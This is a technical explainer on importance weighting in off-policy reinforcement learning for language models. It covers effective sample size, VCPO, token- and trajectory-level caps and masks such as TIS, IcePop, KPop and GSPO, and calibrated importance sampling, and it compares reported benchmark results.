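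The average weight is 1 in every row, but at 32,000 tokens about one trajectory in 6,000 accounts for half of the total weight. More than nine in ten batches of 512 contain no such trajectory, so their updates are usually much too small. When a batch does contain one, that trajectory dominates the update.

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Advantage Matching* that trajectory weights typically shrink with length, which they think usefully encourages concise reasoning. The median column also shows this shrinkage. But averaged over enough batches, exact weights restore the trainer's own mix of short and long responses. The shrinkage creates a lasting bias towards short responses only if something, such as a cap, removes the rare large weights.

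The exponential growth does not depend on the Gaussian assumption. In *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show that independent token ratios with variances $v_t$ give $\mathbb{E}[w^2]=\prod_t(1+v_t)$, whatever their distribution. They also found that in Qwen3-4B, trained on responses of up to 8,000 tokens, the standard deviation of the summed log-ratio closely followed $\sqrt t$ at three points in training, as independence predicts. This supports the statistical model for typical trajectories, but it is weak evidence about the extreme trajectories on which the average squared weight depends.

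Ratios vary more for improbable tokens than for probable ones, so the assumption of equal spread is wrong. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) derives that, for a small update, the variance of a token's ratio is proportional to $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the token's probability under the sampler. The measured exponent was $1.90\pm0.14$, close to the predicted 2. By this rule, a token with probability 0.1 has 8,100 times the ratio variance of a token with probability 0.99. The instability of a trace's weight therefore depends more on the number of uncertain choices in the trace than on its length. Improbable tokens also produced many outliers, so a Gaussian probably understates the instability.

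Differences in $\sigma^2$ between trajectories also increase the average squared weight. If half of the 10,000-token trajectories had $\sigma^2=0.0002$ and the other half 0.0006, it would be 205 instead of 55, although the mean of $\sigma^2$ is unchanged. More lag raises $\sigma$ for all trajectories. Doubling $\sigma$ to 0.04 gives 8,000-token trajectories the same average squared weight that 32,000-token trajectories had before.

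### Effective sample size

A batch's weights show how many of its trajectories really contribute. For $B$ trajectories with weights $w_i$, the *effective sample size* is

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_{i=1}^{B}w_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{B}w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size (ESS) equals the number of trajectories, $B$, when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. If seven trajectories have a weight of 0.2 and an eighth has 6.6, the weights sum to 8 and their squares to 43.84, so the ESS is $8^2/43.84\approx1.5$.

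If the gradients $g_i$ are independent, have equal variance and are unrelated to the weights, the variance of their weighted average $\sum_i\tilde w_i g_i$ is $\sum_i\tilde w_i^2$ times the variance of one gradient, where $\tilde w_i$ is each weight divided by the total. Since $\sum_i\tilde w_i^2 = 1/\mathrm{ESS}$, the eight trajectories above give an estimate about as noisy as an equally weighted average of one and a half trajectories.

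In a large batch, the ESS is about $B/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$. With $\sigma=0.02$, that is 67% of the batch at 1,000 tokens and 1.8% at 10,000. At 32,000 tokens, the formula gives far less than one trajectory for a batch of 512, but the measured ESS is never less than 1. Small batches therefore make extreme cases look better than they are, because they usually miss the trajectories with the largest weights.

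ESS has other limitations. It doesn't depend on rewards or gradients, so a heavily weighted trajectory with an advantage of zero lowers the ESS without adding any noise. It also doesn't depend on the overall scale of the weights. If every weight in a batch were 0.001, the ESS would equal the full batch size, but an update that divides by $B$ would almost vanish.

### Correcting tokens, prefixes or whole trajectories

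The simplest way to keep the ESS high is to multiply fewer token ratios together. A trainer can weight the gradient of token $t$ by that token's ratio alone, by the product of the ratios through $t$ (the *prefix ratio*), or by the ratio for the whole trajectory. The table uses a 10,000-token response with $\sigma=0.02$.

| Weight | Average squared weight at token 1,000 | What still follows the sampler's probabilities |
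|---|---|---|
| Token ratio | 1.0004 | The text before and after the token |
| Prefix ratio | 1.5 | The text after the token |
| Trajectory ratio | 55 | Nothing |

Zhang and colleagues prove that prefix ratios give an unbiased gradient and have lower variance than trajectory ratios. The ratios of later tokens average 1 whatever came before, so leaving them out removes noise. However, the proof assumes that the advantage at each token depends only on the text up to that point. Their method, CTPO, instead gives every token the same advantage, based on the final reward, which depends on how the sampler finished the response.

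For example, suppose a response consists of a choice between methods A and B, followed by an answer. The sampler and the trainer both choose A half the time. The sampler answers correctly 40% of the time after A and 60% after B, while the trainer has improved to 80% after A and stayed at 60% after B. If a single logit controls the choice, its true gradient is $0.25\times(0.8-0.6)=0.05$, which favours A. At the first token, the token ratio and the prefix ratio are both 1, so either one gives an expected gradient of $0.25\times(0.4-0.6)=-0.05$. This pushes the trainer towards B, even though it is now more accurate after A. The trajectory ratio gives responses that start with A a weight of 2 if they are correct and 1/3 if they are wrong, which restores the true gradient of 0.05.

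Prefix ratios correct for differences in how often the trainer and the sampler would produce the text before a token. If the trainer now chose A 90% of the time and the sampler still chose it 50% of the time, token ratios would make the updates to the answer after A only five-ninths as large as they should be. Prefix ratios would restore the updates to their correct size.

Token ratios are nevertheless the usual choice, and Zheng and colleagues explain when they are justified. Write each ratio as $1+\delta_t$. If the deviations are small, then

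$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t)\approx1+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t,$$

and the gradient of the sum on the right is the one that token ratios give. The approximation drops every product of two or more deviations. For it to hold on a single trajectory, the *sum* of the deviations must be small, which is a stronger condition than small deviations at each token. With $\sigma=0.02$, the sum has a standard deviation of 0.63 at 1,000 tokens and 3.6 at 32,000. The bias could still be modest, because it is an average over trajectories and many of the dropped terms cancel.

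Li and colleagues give the exact error. If $L$ is the gain in expected reward that the token-level approximation predicts, the true gain is $L-\Delta$, where

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)\Big(1-\prod_{j>t}\rho_j\Big)\Big].$$

Each term multiplies a token's deviation by the deviation of everything that follows it, so the error comes from pairs of positions. The number of pairs grows as $T^2$, and so does the classical bound on the error. Li and colleagues calculate a bound of 1,677 for 4,096 tokens with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, which is too large to be useful when rewards are between 0 and 1. The KL divergence is the log of the sampler's probability divided by the trainer's, averaged over the sampler's choices. In the Gaussian model it is $\sigma^2/2$, or 0.0002 for $\sigma=0.02$.

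The bounds derived by Li and colleagues reduce the worst-case error to between 4.1 and 8.2 if the KL divergence of the whole trajectory is only 0.01. Even 4.1 is larger than any possible change in expected reward, so the bound could not guarantee that an ordinary update improves the policy, although they call it non-vacuous. The actual error may be far smaller. The bounds also depend on the worst single token, which is why Li and colleagues propose masking whole trajectories.

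Another compromise is the geometric mean of the token ratios, which the GSPO method uses. Its log has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt T$, or 0.0002 at 10,000 tokens in the Gaussian example. This weight is so close to 1 for every trajectory that it corrects almost nothing.

Zhang and colleagues compared the three kinds of ratio on mathematics problems that the models could use Python to solve. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on four competition benchmarks.

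| Method | Ratio | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Token | 43.2 | 54.6 |
| GSPO | Geometric mean | 47.7 | 55.5 |
| CTPO, fixed clipping range | Prefix | – | 55.7 |
| CTPO | Prefix | 51.4 | 58.8 |

The full version of CTPO widens its clipping range in proportion to the square root of the token's position. With a fixed range, CTPO beat GSPO by only 0.2 points on the larger model, so most of the full version's advantage there came from the clipping rule. The benefit of the prefix ratio remains uncertain.

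### Collapse at ten steps of lag

Huang and colleagues kept the full trajectory ratio and studied how it fails. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the MATH dataset while the sampler ran up to ten updates behind the trainer. Each batch had 512 responses of at most 2,048 tokens. They capped the weights at 8, which had delayed collapse the longest in their earlier trials on a smaller model.

The ESS declined first and then collapsed. The KL divergence between sampler and trainer jumped, and training reward and accuracy on 500 held-out problems fell sharply. The same pattern appeared when Qwen2-1.5B was trained on GSM8K with a lag of 12. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the smaller model's accuracy fell almost to zero within about 50 steps.

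Huang and colleagues conclude that a few dominant trajectories cause the collapse. The order of events is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because the ratios would also have spread out and the ESS would also have fallen if the trainer had moved too far for some other reason. Changing the updates and checking whether training still collapses gives better evidence.

### VCPO: smaller steps and a weighted baseline

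In February 2026, Huang and colleagues introduced Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO), which adds two changes to the capped trajectory weights. The first reduces the learning rate $\eta$ when the ESS falls:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{ESS}/B}{r_{\text{on}}}} .$$

Here $r_{\text{on}}$ is the value of $\mathrm{ESS}/B$ at the start of a run without lag. If $r_{\text{on}}$ is 1 and the ESS falls to a quarter of the batch size, the learning rate halves. The rule is based on a common heuristic for optimisers such as AdamW, which scales the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. VCPO treats the ESS as the true batch size and computes it from the weights before capping them.

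The reference value $r_{\text{on}}$ was 1.0 for the MATH and Countdown runs but 0.55 for a task with tool calls and responses of up to 12,288 tokens, so almost half of the effective sample was lost before any lag was added. In the Gaussian model, a standard deviation of 0.007 per token would be enough to cause this loss at the maximum length.

A smaller learning rate shrinks the whole step, including the useful part, and doesn't make the gradient's direction more accurate. AdamW also blends each gradient into a running average, so a noisy batch still affects later steps.

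The second change is a baseline that accounts for the weights. The estimate from one trajectory is now $w(R-b)S$, where $S$ is its summed token gradient. Repeating the earlier derivation, which minimised the average squared length of the estimate, gives

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[w^2\lVert S\rVert^2R\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[w^2\lVert S\rVert^2\big]} .$$

This is the on-policy optimal baseline with an extra factor of $w^2$. VCPO estimates it from the trajectories in the batch. Suppose a batch contains two trajectories with gradients of equal length, one with weight 10 and reward 1, and the other with weight 1 and reward 0. The baseline is $100/101\approx0.99$, so the first trajectory's gradient gets a multiplier of $10\times0.01\approx0.1$ and the second's gets −0.99. If the baseline were the mean reward, 0.5, the multipliers would be 5 and −0.5.

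The baseline thus nearly cancels the contribution of the trajectory that would otherwise have dominated. The derivation guarantees an unbiased gradient only if the baseline is fixed in advance, but this baseline depends on the rewards it adjusts. The more one trajectory dominates, the closer the baseline comes to that trajectory's reward. Part of the added stability may therefore come from bias.

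Computing the baseline requires the length of every trajectory's gradient. A simple implementation would run the backward pass twice, once to find these lengths and again to apply the baseline. VCPO needs only one pass, because the final gradient is linear in $b$:

$$\hat g=\frac1B\Big(\sum_iw_iR_iS_i-b\sum_iw_iS_i\Big).$$

The trainer accumulates the two sums separately and combines them once it knows $b$. For Qwen2.5-7B with 8,192-token sequences, this lengthened each step by 19%, compared with 100% for the two-pass version, and used 14% more memory.

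### How well VCPO works

The table compares VCPO with *synchronous* training, in which the trainer waits for fresh samples. All runs used Qwen2.5-7B, and accuracy is in per cent.

| Task | Maximum lag with VCPO | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, VCPO | GPU hours, synchronous | GPU hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10 | 38.4 | 41.9 | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0 | 71.6 | 134.4 | 92.8 |
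| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7 | 27.8 | 420.2 | 168.9 |

VCPO roughly matched the accuracy of synchronous training in less time. In the tool-use task, where the model could make up to five tool calls per problem, training with capped trajectory weights alone collapsed after a brief spike in the gradient, even at a lag of only two. VCPO finished this task 2.5 times as fast as synchronous training, partly because it stopped after 220 steps instead of 300. Per step, it was about 1.8 times as fast. The two methods' accuracy differed by the equivalent of a third of one AIME question.

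Huang and colleagues tested VCPO on GSM8K, with a lag of 12, against caps, masks, GSPO, the optimal token baseline and higher-precision arithmetic. Most alternatives collapsed, some later than others, while VCPO stayed stable and matched synchronous training. They deliberately used older graphics cards with a larger engine mismatch, so the test was harsher than most developers would face.

Both parts of VCPO, the learning-rate rule and the baseline, seem to help. In the MATH runs at a lag of ten, adding either one to the capped weights improved stability and accuracy, and adding both worked best. A fixed learning rate one-tenth as large also made training more stable, but the model learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy. VCPO's gain therefore doesn't come only from taking smaller steps throughout.

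Huang and colleagues also found that VCPO's baseline alone kept training stable, while training with the optimal token baseline eventually collapsed. They blame the collapse on that baseline's shortcut for estimating gradient size from token probabilities, because the estimates correlated only weakly with the true size. But the version of the optimal token baseline they tested also lacked the off-policy weights, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

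In the most extreme test of VCPO, Qwen2.5-7B remained stable with a maximum lag of 128 updates and matched synchronous training, though many trajectories in the queue had a shorter lag. Such a long lag has little practical value, because the speed gain had already levelled off by a lag of ten. The long tool-use task, where the product of ratios is most likely to cause instability, was tested only at a lag of two. None of the experiments used a mixture-of-experts model, so it is unknown whether VCPO remains stable despite the sudden jumps in probability that routing causes.

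## How do caps and masks on the weights trade bias for variance?

An off-policy ratio averages 1 over the sampler's choices, but a single token or trajectory can have a ratio in the hundreds. A cap lowers every weight above a limit to that limit, and a mask sets weights outside a range to zero. Both reduce the variance of the gradient estimate but add some bias. The size of the bias depends on which tokens lose weight, so two rules that alter the same number of tokens can have very different effects.

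### What a cap costs

Let $w$ be a sample's exact weight and $g$ its unweighted gradient, that is, its advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. A cap at $C$ replaces $w$ with $\min(w,C)$. This removes the excess $(w-C)_+$, which is $w-C$ above the cap and zero below it. The bias is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(w,C)\,g]-\mathbb{E}[w\,g]=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w-C)_+\,g\big],$$

the expected gradient carried by the excess, with its sign reversed. It is small if weights rarely exceed $C$, or if the gradients of the heavily weighted samples cancel out.

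In return, the cap limits the variance. The capped weight is never more than $C$ and never more than $w$, so its square is at most $C\,w$. Since the exact weights average 1, the average squared weight is at most $C$, however extreme the exact weights are. If no $g$ is longer than $b$, the mean-squared error of an average over $N$ independent samples is at most

$$b^2\big(\mathbb{E}[(w-C)_+]\big)^2+\frac{b^2C}{N}.$$

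A larger batch shrinks only the second term, so larger batches favour a higher cap.

In a batch of four trajectories with weights 0.5, 1, 1.2 and 9.3, the last one holds 78% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is about 1.6. Capping the weights at 2 raises the effective sample size to about 3.3 and cuts the last trajectory's share to 43%. Masking that trajectory instead gives an effective sample size of about 2.7.

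Suppose the last trajectory has a gradient of +1 and the others −1. The exact weights give an average update of 1.65, the cap gives −0.18 and the mask gives −0.68, so both rules reverse the direction of the update. On one batch this may be an improvement, because a lone trajectory with a weight of 9.3 could be a fluke. But if such trajectories tend to have positive gradients, averaging over more batches will not correct the reversal.

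The table shows the trade-off for 10,000-token responses, using trajectory weights from the Gaussian model of token ratios with a standard deviation of 0.02 per token.

| Rule | Average weight | Average squared weight | Effective share of a large batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 55 | 1.8% |
| Cap at 8 | 0.68 | 2.7 | 17% |
| Cap at 2 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 33% |
| Mask above 2 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 30% |

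Capping each trajectory's weight at 2 removes 57% of the total weight, all of it from trajectories that are more probable under the trainer than under the sampler. Capping each *token's* ratio at 2 would not change this response's weight, because its token ratios are all within a few per cent of 1. Token-level caps and masks matter when the trainer and sampler occasionally assign very different probabilities to a single token, as happens in mixture-of-experts models.

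### Capping or masking single tokens

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced truncated importance sampling (TIS) in August 2025 to correct for engine mismatch. It multiplies each token's gradient by

$$\min(k_t,\,C),$$

where $k_t$ is the engine-mismatch factor in the token's off-policy ratio. PPO's clip deals with policy lag separately. TIS shrinks an extreme token's weight to $C$ but keeps the token in the update. According to *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, TIS stabilises training even if the sampler runs at much lower numerical precision. *AIS* (2026) keeps the cap but varies the strength of the correction from batch to batch.

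IcePop masks extreme tokens instead of capping them. It comes from the Ling Team at Inclusion AI, part of the Chinese company Ant Group, whose report *Every Step Evolves* (2025) gives the weight as

$$M(k_t)=\begin{cases}k_t&\text{if }\alpha\le k_t\le\beta,\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with a default range of 0.5 to 5. The mask drops an extreme token and keeps the rest of the trajectory. Dropping a token with a ratio of 0.3 does little for the variance, because its weight was already small. The Ling Team's reason for doing so is that a large discrepancy makes the token's gradient untrustworthy. They found that the small disturbances TIS lets through build up until accuracy stops improving.

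They also prove that once the gap between the engines is large enough, it grows by at least a constant factor with each update. But they assume that the biased part of the gradient widens the gap in proportion to the gap's current size, and this assumption already contains most of the conclusion.

On Ring-mini-2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 16.8 billion parameters, the uncorrected run's reward collapsed after about 200 steps, while runs with TIS, which caps the weights, and IcePop, which masks them, both stayed stable for 600. IcePop raised the model's AIME 2025 score by more than 14% from a base of 63%, and finished about 6% ahead of TIS in relative terms. In this comparison, the mask's advantage over the cap was mainly in accuracy, not stability. IcePop dropped only one or two tokens in a thousand, mostly ones where the model was uncertain.

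The best range is less clear. *Every Step Evolves* reports that narrowing the range to 0.5–2 destabilised training but widening it to 0.4–5 did not. But Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026) report, in a post introducing a successor to IcePop, that the gap between the engines grew dramatically with the 0.4–5 range.

Guo and colleagues also noticed that IcePop masked fewer tokens as training went on, even though the gap was widening. They blame the fixed range. Ratios vary more for improbable tokens, so the range masks too many of those and misses serious disagreements about probable ones. Their method, KPop, measures the disagreement with a binary KL divergence, which treats the vocabulary as two outcomes: this token or any other. With $p$ for the trainer's probability and $q$ for the sampler's,

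$$D(p,q)=p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

KPop drops a token if either $D(p,q)$ or $D(q,p)$ exceeds a threshold, and otherwise gives it the weight $k_t$.

With a threshold of 2, the two masks can make opposite choices:

| Trainer's probability | Sampler's probability | Ratio | Larger divergence | IcePop | KPop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.33 | 0.001 | Drops | Keeps |
| 0.7 | 0.9999 | 0.70 | 2.15 | Keeps | Drops |
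| 0.1 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.37 | Drops | Keeps |

In the last row, KPop keeps the token at its full weight of 100, so unlike IcePop and TIS, it doesn't bound the variance.

### Capping or masking whole trajectories

When the sampler picks a token that has almost no probability under the trainer, a token-level mask removes that token but keeps the text after it in the update, even though the trainer would hardly ever have reached that text. A rule based on the trajectory ratio $K=\prod_t k_t$ can reduce the weight of the whole response or drop it.

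Li and Liu (2025) favour a cap, $\min(K,C)$, to contain the exponential growth in variance. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) also developed masks for whole trajectories after four Qwen3-14B-Base runs, some of them nominally on-policy, collapsed on tool-use tasks. A trajectory mask gives every token the weight $K$ if $K$ lies within a range and drops the entire response otherwise.

Few long responses have a $K$ near 1. In the Gaussian example, only 17% of 10,000-token responses have a $K$ between 0.5 and 2. Liu, Li and colleagues therefore also offer a mask based on the geometric mean of the token ratios, whose spread doesn't grow with response length. But the mean can hide a single extreme ratio. One ratio of 100 among 1,000 tokens raises it only from 1 to 1.005.

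Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) uses the same average as its weight. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *P1-VL*, write the ratio for a response $y$ of $T$ tokens as

$$s=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T}$$

and use it in PPO's clipped objective in place of the token ratio. Because $s$ stays so close to 1, the clipping range must be tiny, and a typical setting is 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above. If $s$ passes the edge in the direction of the update, the clip drops the whole response. If it passes the other edge, the response stays in the update at a weight that is still nearly 1.

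CISPO, which the Chinese company MiniMax introduced with its M1 model, returns to single tokens and keeps those that PPO's clip would remove from the gradient. It clips the ratio between the current and old policies to fixed bounds, then uses the result as a constant multiplier:

$$\operatorname{clip}(r_t,\,l,\,u)\;A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

With an upper bound of 1.2 on the ratio, a token with ratio 1.5 and advantage +1 contributes nothing to the gradient under PPO but keeps a weight of 1.2 under CISPO. CISPO drops no tokens from the update, so it keeps reinforcing positive-advantage tokens that the model has already made more probable.

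To compare the rules, take a response of 1,000 tokens with a positive advantage. One token has a ratio of 100 and the rest have a ratio of 1.

| Rule | Extreme token | Other 999 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TIS, cap at 2 | Shrunk to 2 | Kept at 1 |
| IcePop, 0.5 to 5 | Dropped | Kept at 1 |
| KPop, threshold 2 | Dropped if the trainer's probability is above about 0.5, otherwise kept at 100 | Kept at 1 |
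| Trajectory cap at 2 | Shrunk to 2 | Raised to 2 |
| Trajectory mask, 0.5 to 2 | Dropped | Dropped |
| GSPO, upper edge 1.0004 | Dropped | Dropped |
| CISPO | Shrunk to the upper bound | Kept at 1 |

If the advantage were negative, GSPO would keep the whole response at a weight of 1.005, and the other rows would stay the same.

Developers can also combine these rules. The open-source training framework verl has separate settings for capping weights and for rejecting tokens or responses outside a band. swift's *Training-Inference-Mismatch* guide describes a mask that drops a response only if it both exceeds a threshold and has a negative advantage. One argument for this asymmetry is that a response's probability cannot rise above 1, while its log-probability can fall without limit.

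### Separating confidence from discrepancy

In September 2026, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argued that fixed caps act on the wrong quantity. A ratio mixes how much the engines disagree with how confident the model is. To separate the two, they compare the *odds* that each engine gives a token, meaning its probability divided by the probability of everything else. They write $e^{\varepsilon_t}$ for the trainer's odds divided by the sampler's:

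$$e^{\varepsilon_t}=\frac{p_t\,(1-q_t)}{(1-p_t)\,q_t},\qquad k_t=p_t+(1-p_t)\,e^{\varepsilon_t}.$$

The second equation is exact. Suppose the trainer gives a token three times the odds that the sampler does, so that $e^{\varepsilon_t}=3$. The ratio is 2.6 if the trainer's probability is 0.2, but only 1.02 if it is 0.99. A cap at 2 would reduce the weight in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second, even though the odds differ by the same factor in both.

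Yu and colleagues measured $\varepsilon_t$ on about 12 million tokens from Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, a small mixture-of-experts model. Across tokens ranging from very uncertain to almost certain, the typical spread of $\varepsilon_t$ varied by a factor of 1.8, while the spread of the log-ratio varied by a factor of about 320,000. A given value of $\varepsilon_t$ is therefore about equally unusual at any level of confidence, which is a reason to apply a single threshold to $\varepsilon_t$ instead of to the ratio.

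Their method, calibrated importance sampling, limits $e^{\varepsilon_t}$ to $1+\lambda$. In terms of the ratio, the weight is

$$\min\big(k_t,\ 1+\lambda(1-p_t)\big).$$

With the default $\lambda=2.3$, the cap is 2.84 for a token with probability 0.2 and 1.023 for one with probability 0.99. It is looser than a fixed cap of 2 for tokens with probability below about 0.57 and tighter for those above. Like TIS, it shrinks extreme weights without dropping any tokens.

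For nearly certain tokens, the cap is so close to 1 that it is sensitive to rounding in the stored probabilities. Yu and colleagues therefore replace $1-p_t$ with 0.005 whenever it is smaller. Without this floor, the smallest model's average accuracy fell from 34.78% to 29.02%.

The method sets no lower limit on the ratio because small ratios add little variance. When $\varepsilon_t$ is negative, the ratio lies between $p_t$ and 1, but when it is positive, the ratio has no such bound. On about 511,000 tokens scored by a trained version of the model, ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance. This figure may overstate the upper tail's contribution because an earlier checkpoint wrote the text. The text could therefore contain tokens that the later sampler would almost never choose, and a tiny sampler probability produces a huge ratio.

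Yu and colleagues prove that the mean-squared error is bounded, as above, by a squared bias from the removed excess plus a variance term of at most $b^2(1+\lambda)^2/N$. They acknowledge that any finite cap has a similar bound, so the theorem is no reason to prefer theirs. Direct estimates on the untrained model offer some support for their calibrated cap, with a bias of 0.0064 compared with 0.0078 for TIS. The calibrated cap also added less variance than the exact ratio (0.0081 compared with 0.0132).

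### The comparison on three models

Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on the GSM8K word problems for 87 steps, with four responses per question and at most 1,024 tokens per response. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, with the standard deviation over three training seeds. "FP16" means both engines used a more precise 16-bit number format and no importance weights.

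| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.93 | 35.21 | 67.84 |
| No correction | 30.99 ± 0.22 | 35.83 ± 1.08 | 68.26 ± 0.27 |
| Exact token ratio | 32.48 ± 1.21 | 35.47 ± 0.34 | 68.72 ± 0.30 |
| TIS, cap at 2 | 31.40 ± 2.47 | 36.02 ± 0.51 | 69.14 ± 0.30 |
| IcePop, 0.5 to 5 | 34.18 ± 0.55 | 36.73 ± 0.73 | 68.99 ± 0.51 |
| KPop, threshold 2 | 33.50 ± 1.04 | 36.22 ± 0.74 | 69.06 ± 0.29 |
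| Trajectory cap at 2 | 32.28 ± 0.86 | 35.95 ± 0.20 | 68.99 ± 0.61 |
| Trajectory mask, 0.5 to 2 | 31.15 ± 0.67 | 36.10 ± 0.71 | 68.68 ± 0.15 |
| GSPO | 28.90 ± 1.25 | 36.47 ± 0.43 | 69.23 ± 0.16 |
| FP16 | 31.02 ± 0.39 | 36.07 ± 0.61 | 68.53 ± 0.31 |
| Calibrated | 34.78 ± 0.25 | 37.16 ± 0.73 | 69.88 ± 0.55 |

On the smallest model, calibrated importance sampling clearly beats no correction, by 3.8 points with little variation between seeds. Its lead over IcePop is much less certain, at 0.6 points with a standard error of about 0.35. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite the gap is 0.4 points, smaller than its standard error of 0.6. The calibrated method came first on all three models, which would be surprising if all the methods were equally good, but these runs are not enough to establish a reliable margin over the runner-up.

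Tuning also favours the new method, because Yu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ on the smallest model and left the other methods at their default settings. Of the eight values they report on that model, only the best beat IcePop's 34.18%. The positive values among the other seven scored between 32.53% and 34.08%, so the method works over a wide range of $\lambda$.

On the smallest model, TIS scored barely higher on average than no correction, but its results varied so much between seeds that it could be considerably better or worse. On the largest model, it scored slightly higher than IcePop. The exact token ratio did better than TIS on the smallest model and worse on the other two. So whether masking beats capping, or capping beats the exact ratio, depends on the model.

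The training records for the smallest model show the effect on variance more clearly. The gradient norm peaked at about 70 on average with the exact ratio and 29 with KPop, but below 4 with TIS, IcePop and the calibrated cap. The trajectory mask rejected 95% of responses, though they averaged only about 300 tokens. Most of each batch therefore contributed nothing to the gradient, which probably explains why the mask did no better than leaving the mismatch uncorrected.

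KPop's result comes from a corrected version. The training framework had computed the divergence in single precision, where many probabilities round to exactly 1 and the formula fails, so it masked 22% of tokens. After Yu and colleagues fixed the arithmetic, it masked 0.45%.

### Why two small changes ruined training

Two variants left the smallest model far worse than before training. In one, Yu and colleagues kept the calibrated cap but also raised small weights so that none was below $(1+p_t)/2$. Accuracy fell to 6.01%, with a standard deviation of only 0.50.

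If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the sampler gives it 0.1, the exact weight is 0.01. This variant gives it a weight of 0.5, which is fifty times too large. Yu and colleagues conclude that a correction should leave small weights alone, because raising them adds bias without removing much variance.

A likely mechanism is that a minimum weight keeps updates from fading. If updates keep making a token less probable under the trainer than under the sampler, its exact weight shrinks and the updates weaken. With a minimum weight of one half, they stay strong. The result for IcePop fits this explanation, because most of the tokens it masks have ratios below 0.5. Masking changes a weight of 0.01 to 0, which is close to its correct value.

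Uncorrected training may have avoided collapse because PPO's clip acted as a form of correction. The uncorrected runs never recomputed the old probabilities with the training software, so their PPO ratio probably compared the trainer directly with the sampler. In that case, the clip would have dropped tokens with a low ratio and a negative advantage, instead of giving them a weight of 1 as uncorrected training supposedly does.

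The other failure came from a fixed cap of 1.13. Yu and colleagues chose this value because it shrinks the weights of about as many tokens as the calibrated cap, 4.3% compared with 3.8%. Accuracy fell to 8.88%, with a standard deviation of 9.24 across three seeds. Given this mean and spread, no seed can have scored above 22%, so all three ended below the untrained model.

A low fixed cap mainly reduces the weights of uncertain tokens. When a token's odds are three times as high under the trainer as under the sampler, the cap cuts its weight from 2.6 to 1.13 if its trainer probability is 0.2, but leaves its weight at 1.02 if that probability is 0.99. Because the cap leaves ratios below 1 unchanged, the average weight of uncertain tokens falls below 1. Updates then consistently give too little weight to tokens that are more probable under the trainer than under the sampler. The calibrated cap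 acts on a similar number of tokens, but 83% of them have a probability of at least 0.9, so their weights are cut only slightly.

This collapse would have been hard to predict from training reward alone, and its timing is unclear. During the last third of training, the runs with a cap of 1.13 answered 78% of the *training* questions correctly, compared with 73% for uncorrected runs, but the final models answered only 15% of GSM8K's test questions correctly. Either training collapsed in the last few steps, or the damage appeared only under the test conditions, which used a slightly different prompt and always took the most probable next token.

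All of these runs were short and used models with mixture-of-experts layers. Caps and masks may work less well in longer training. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that both sometimes only delayed training collapse.

### Rules in released models

The Ling Team used IcePop, with its default range of 0.5 to 5, for the stage of Ring-1T's training that covered mathematics, code, science and logic. Ring-1T is a trillion-parameter model released in October 2025. Each step of that stage used 480 questions, with eight responses of up to 65,536 tokens per question. In the team's earlier tests with plain GRPO, the gradient and the gap between engines had both grown rapidly. The team went back to plain GRPO for the next stage, which covered general tasks with responses half as long.

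The developers' documents differ on what kept training stable for the successor, Ring-2.6-1T. *Ling and Ring 2.6 Technical Report* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits KPop with keeping training stable while the model learned from coding, search and tool use, but the model card for *Ring-2.6-1T* names IcePop. The two names may not refer to the same part of the system, because the report uses "KPop" for a whole training framework with asynchronous scheduling.

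Other developers have chosen rules that apply to whole trajectories. Liu, Li and colleagues say that DeepSeek-V3.2 adopted their geometric-mean mask and that Cognition used a trajectory mask for its code-search model, SWE-grep. Luo and colleagues used GSPO and a geometric-mean mask to train P1-VL, a family of open models for physics problems with diagrams. MiniMax's CISPO, by contrast, keeps every token in the update.

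## What do smooth gates change compared with hard cut-offs?

PPO's clip and the masks on extreme ratios switch off a token's gradient at a fixed threshold. With a band from 0.8 to 1.2 and a positive advantage, a token with ratio 1.19 gets a weight of 1.19 and a token with ratio 1.21 gets none, although the two ratios are almost equally far from 1. Inside the band, the rule doesn't reduce the weight at all, whether the ratio is still 1 or close to the threshold. A smooth gate lowers the weight gradually as the ratio moves away from 1.

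The limits of a hard band are also difficult to choose. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) compared two bands at a staleness of 1,024, where the trainer reuses each set of samples for many updates. A band from 0.8 to 1.2 clipped many tokens, and accuracy levelled off early. A band from 0 to 5 kept those tokens and learning was faster at first, but training collapsed midway. The paper traces such collapses to negative updates on text that the model being trained is now very unlikely to generate.

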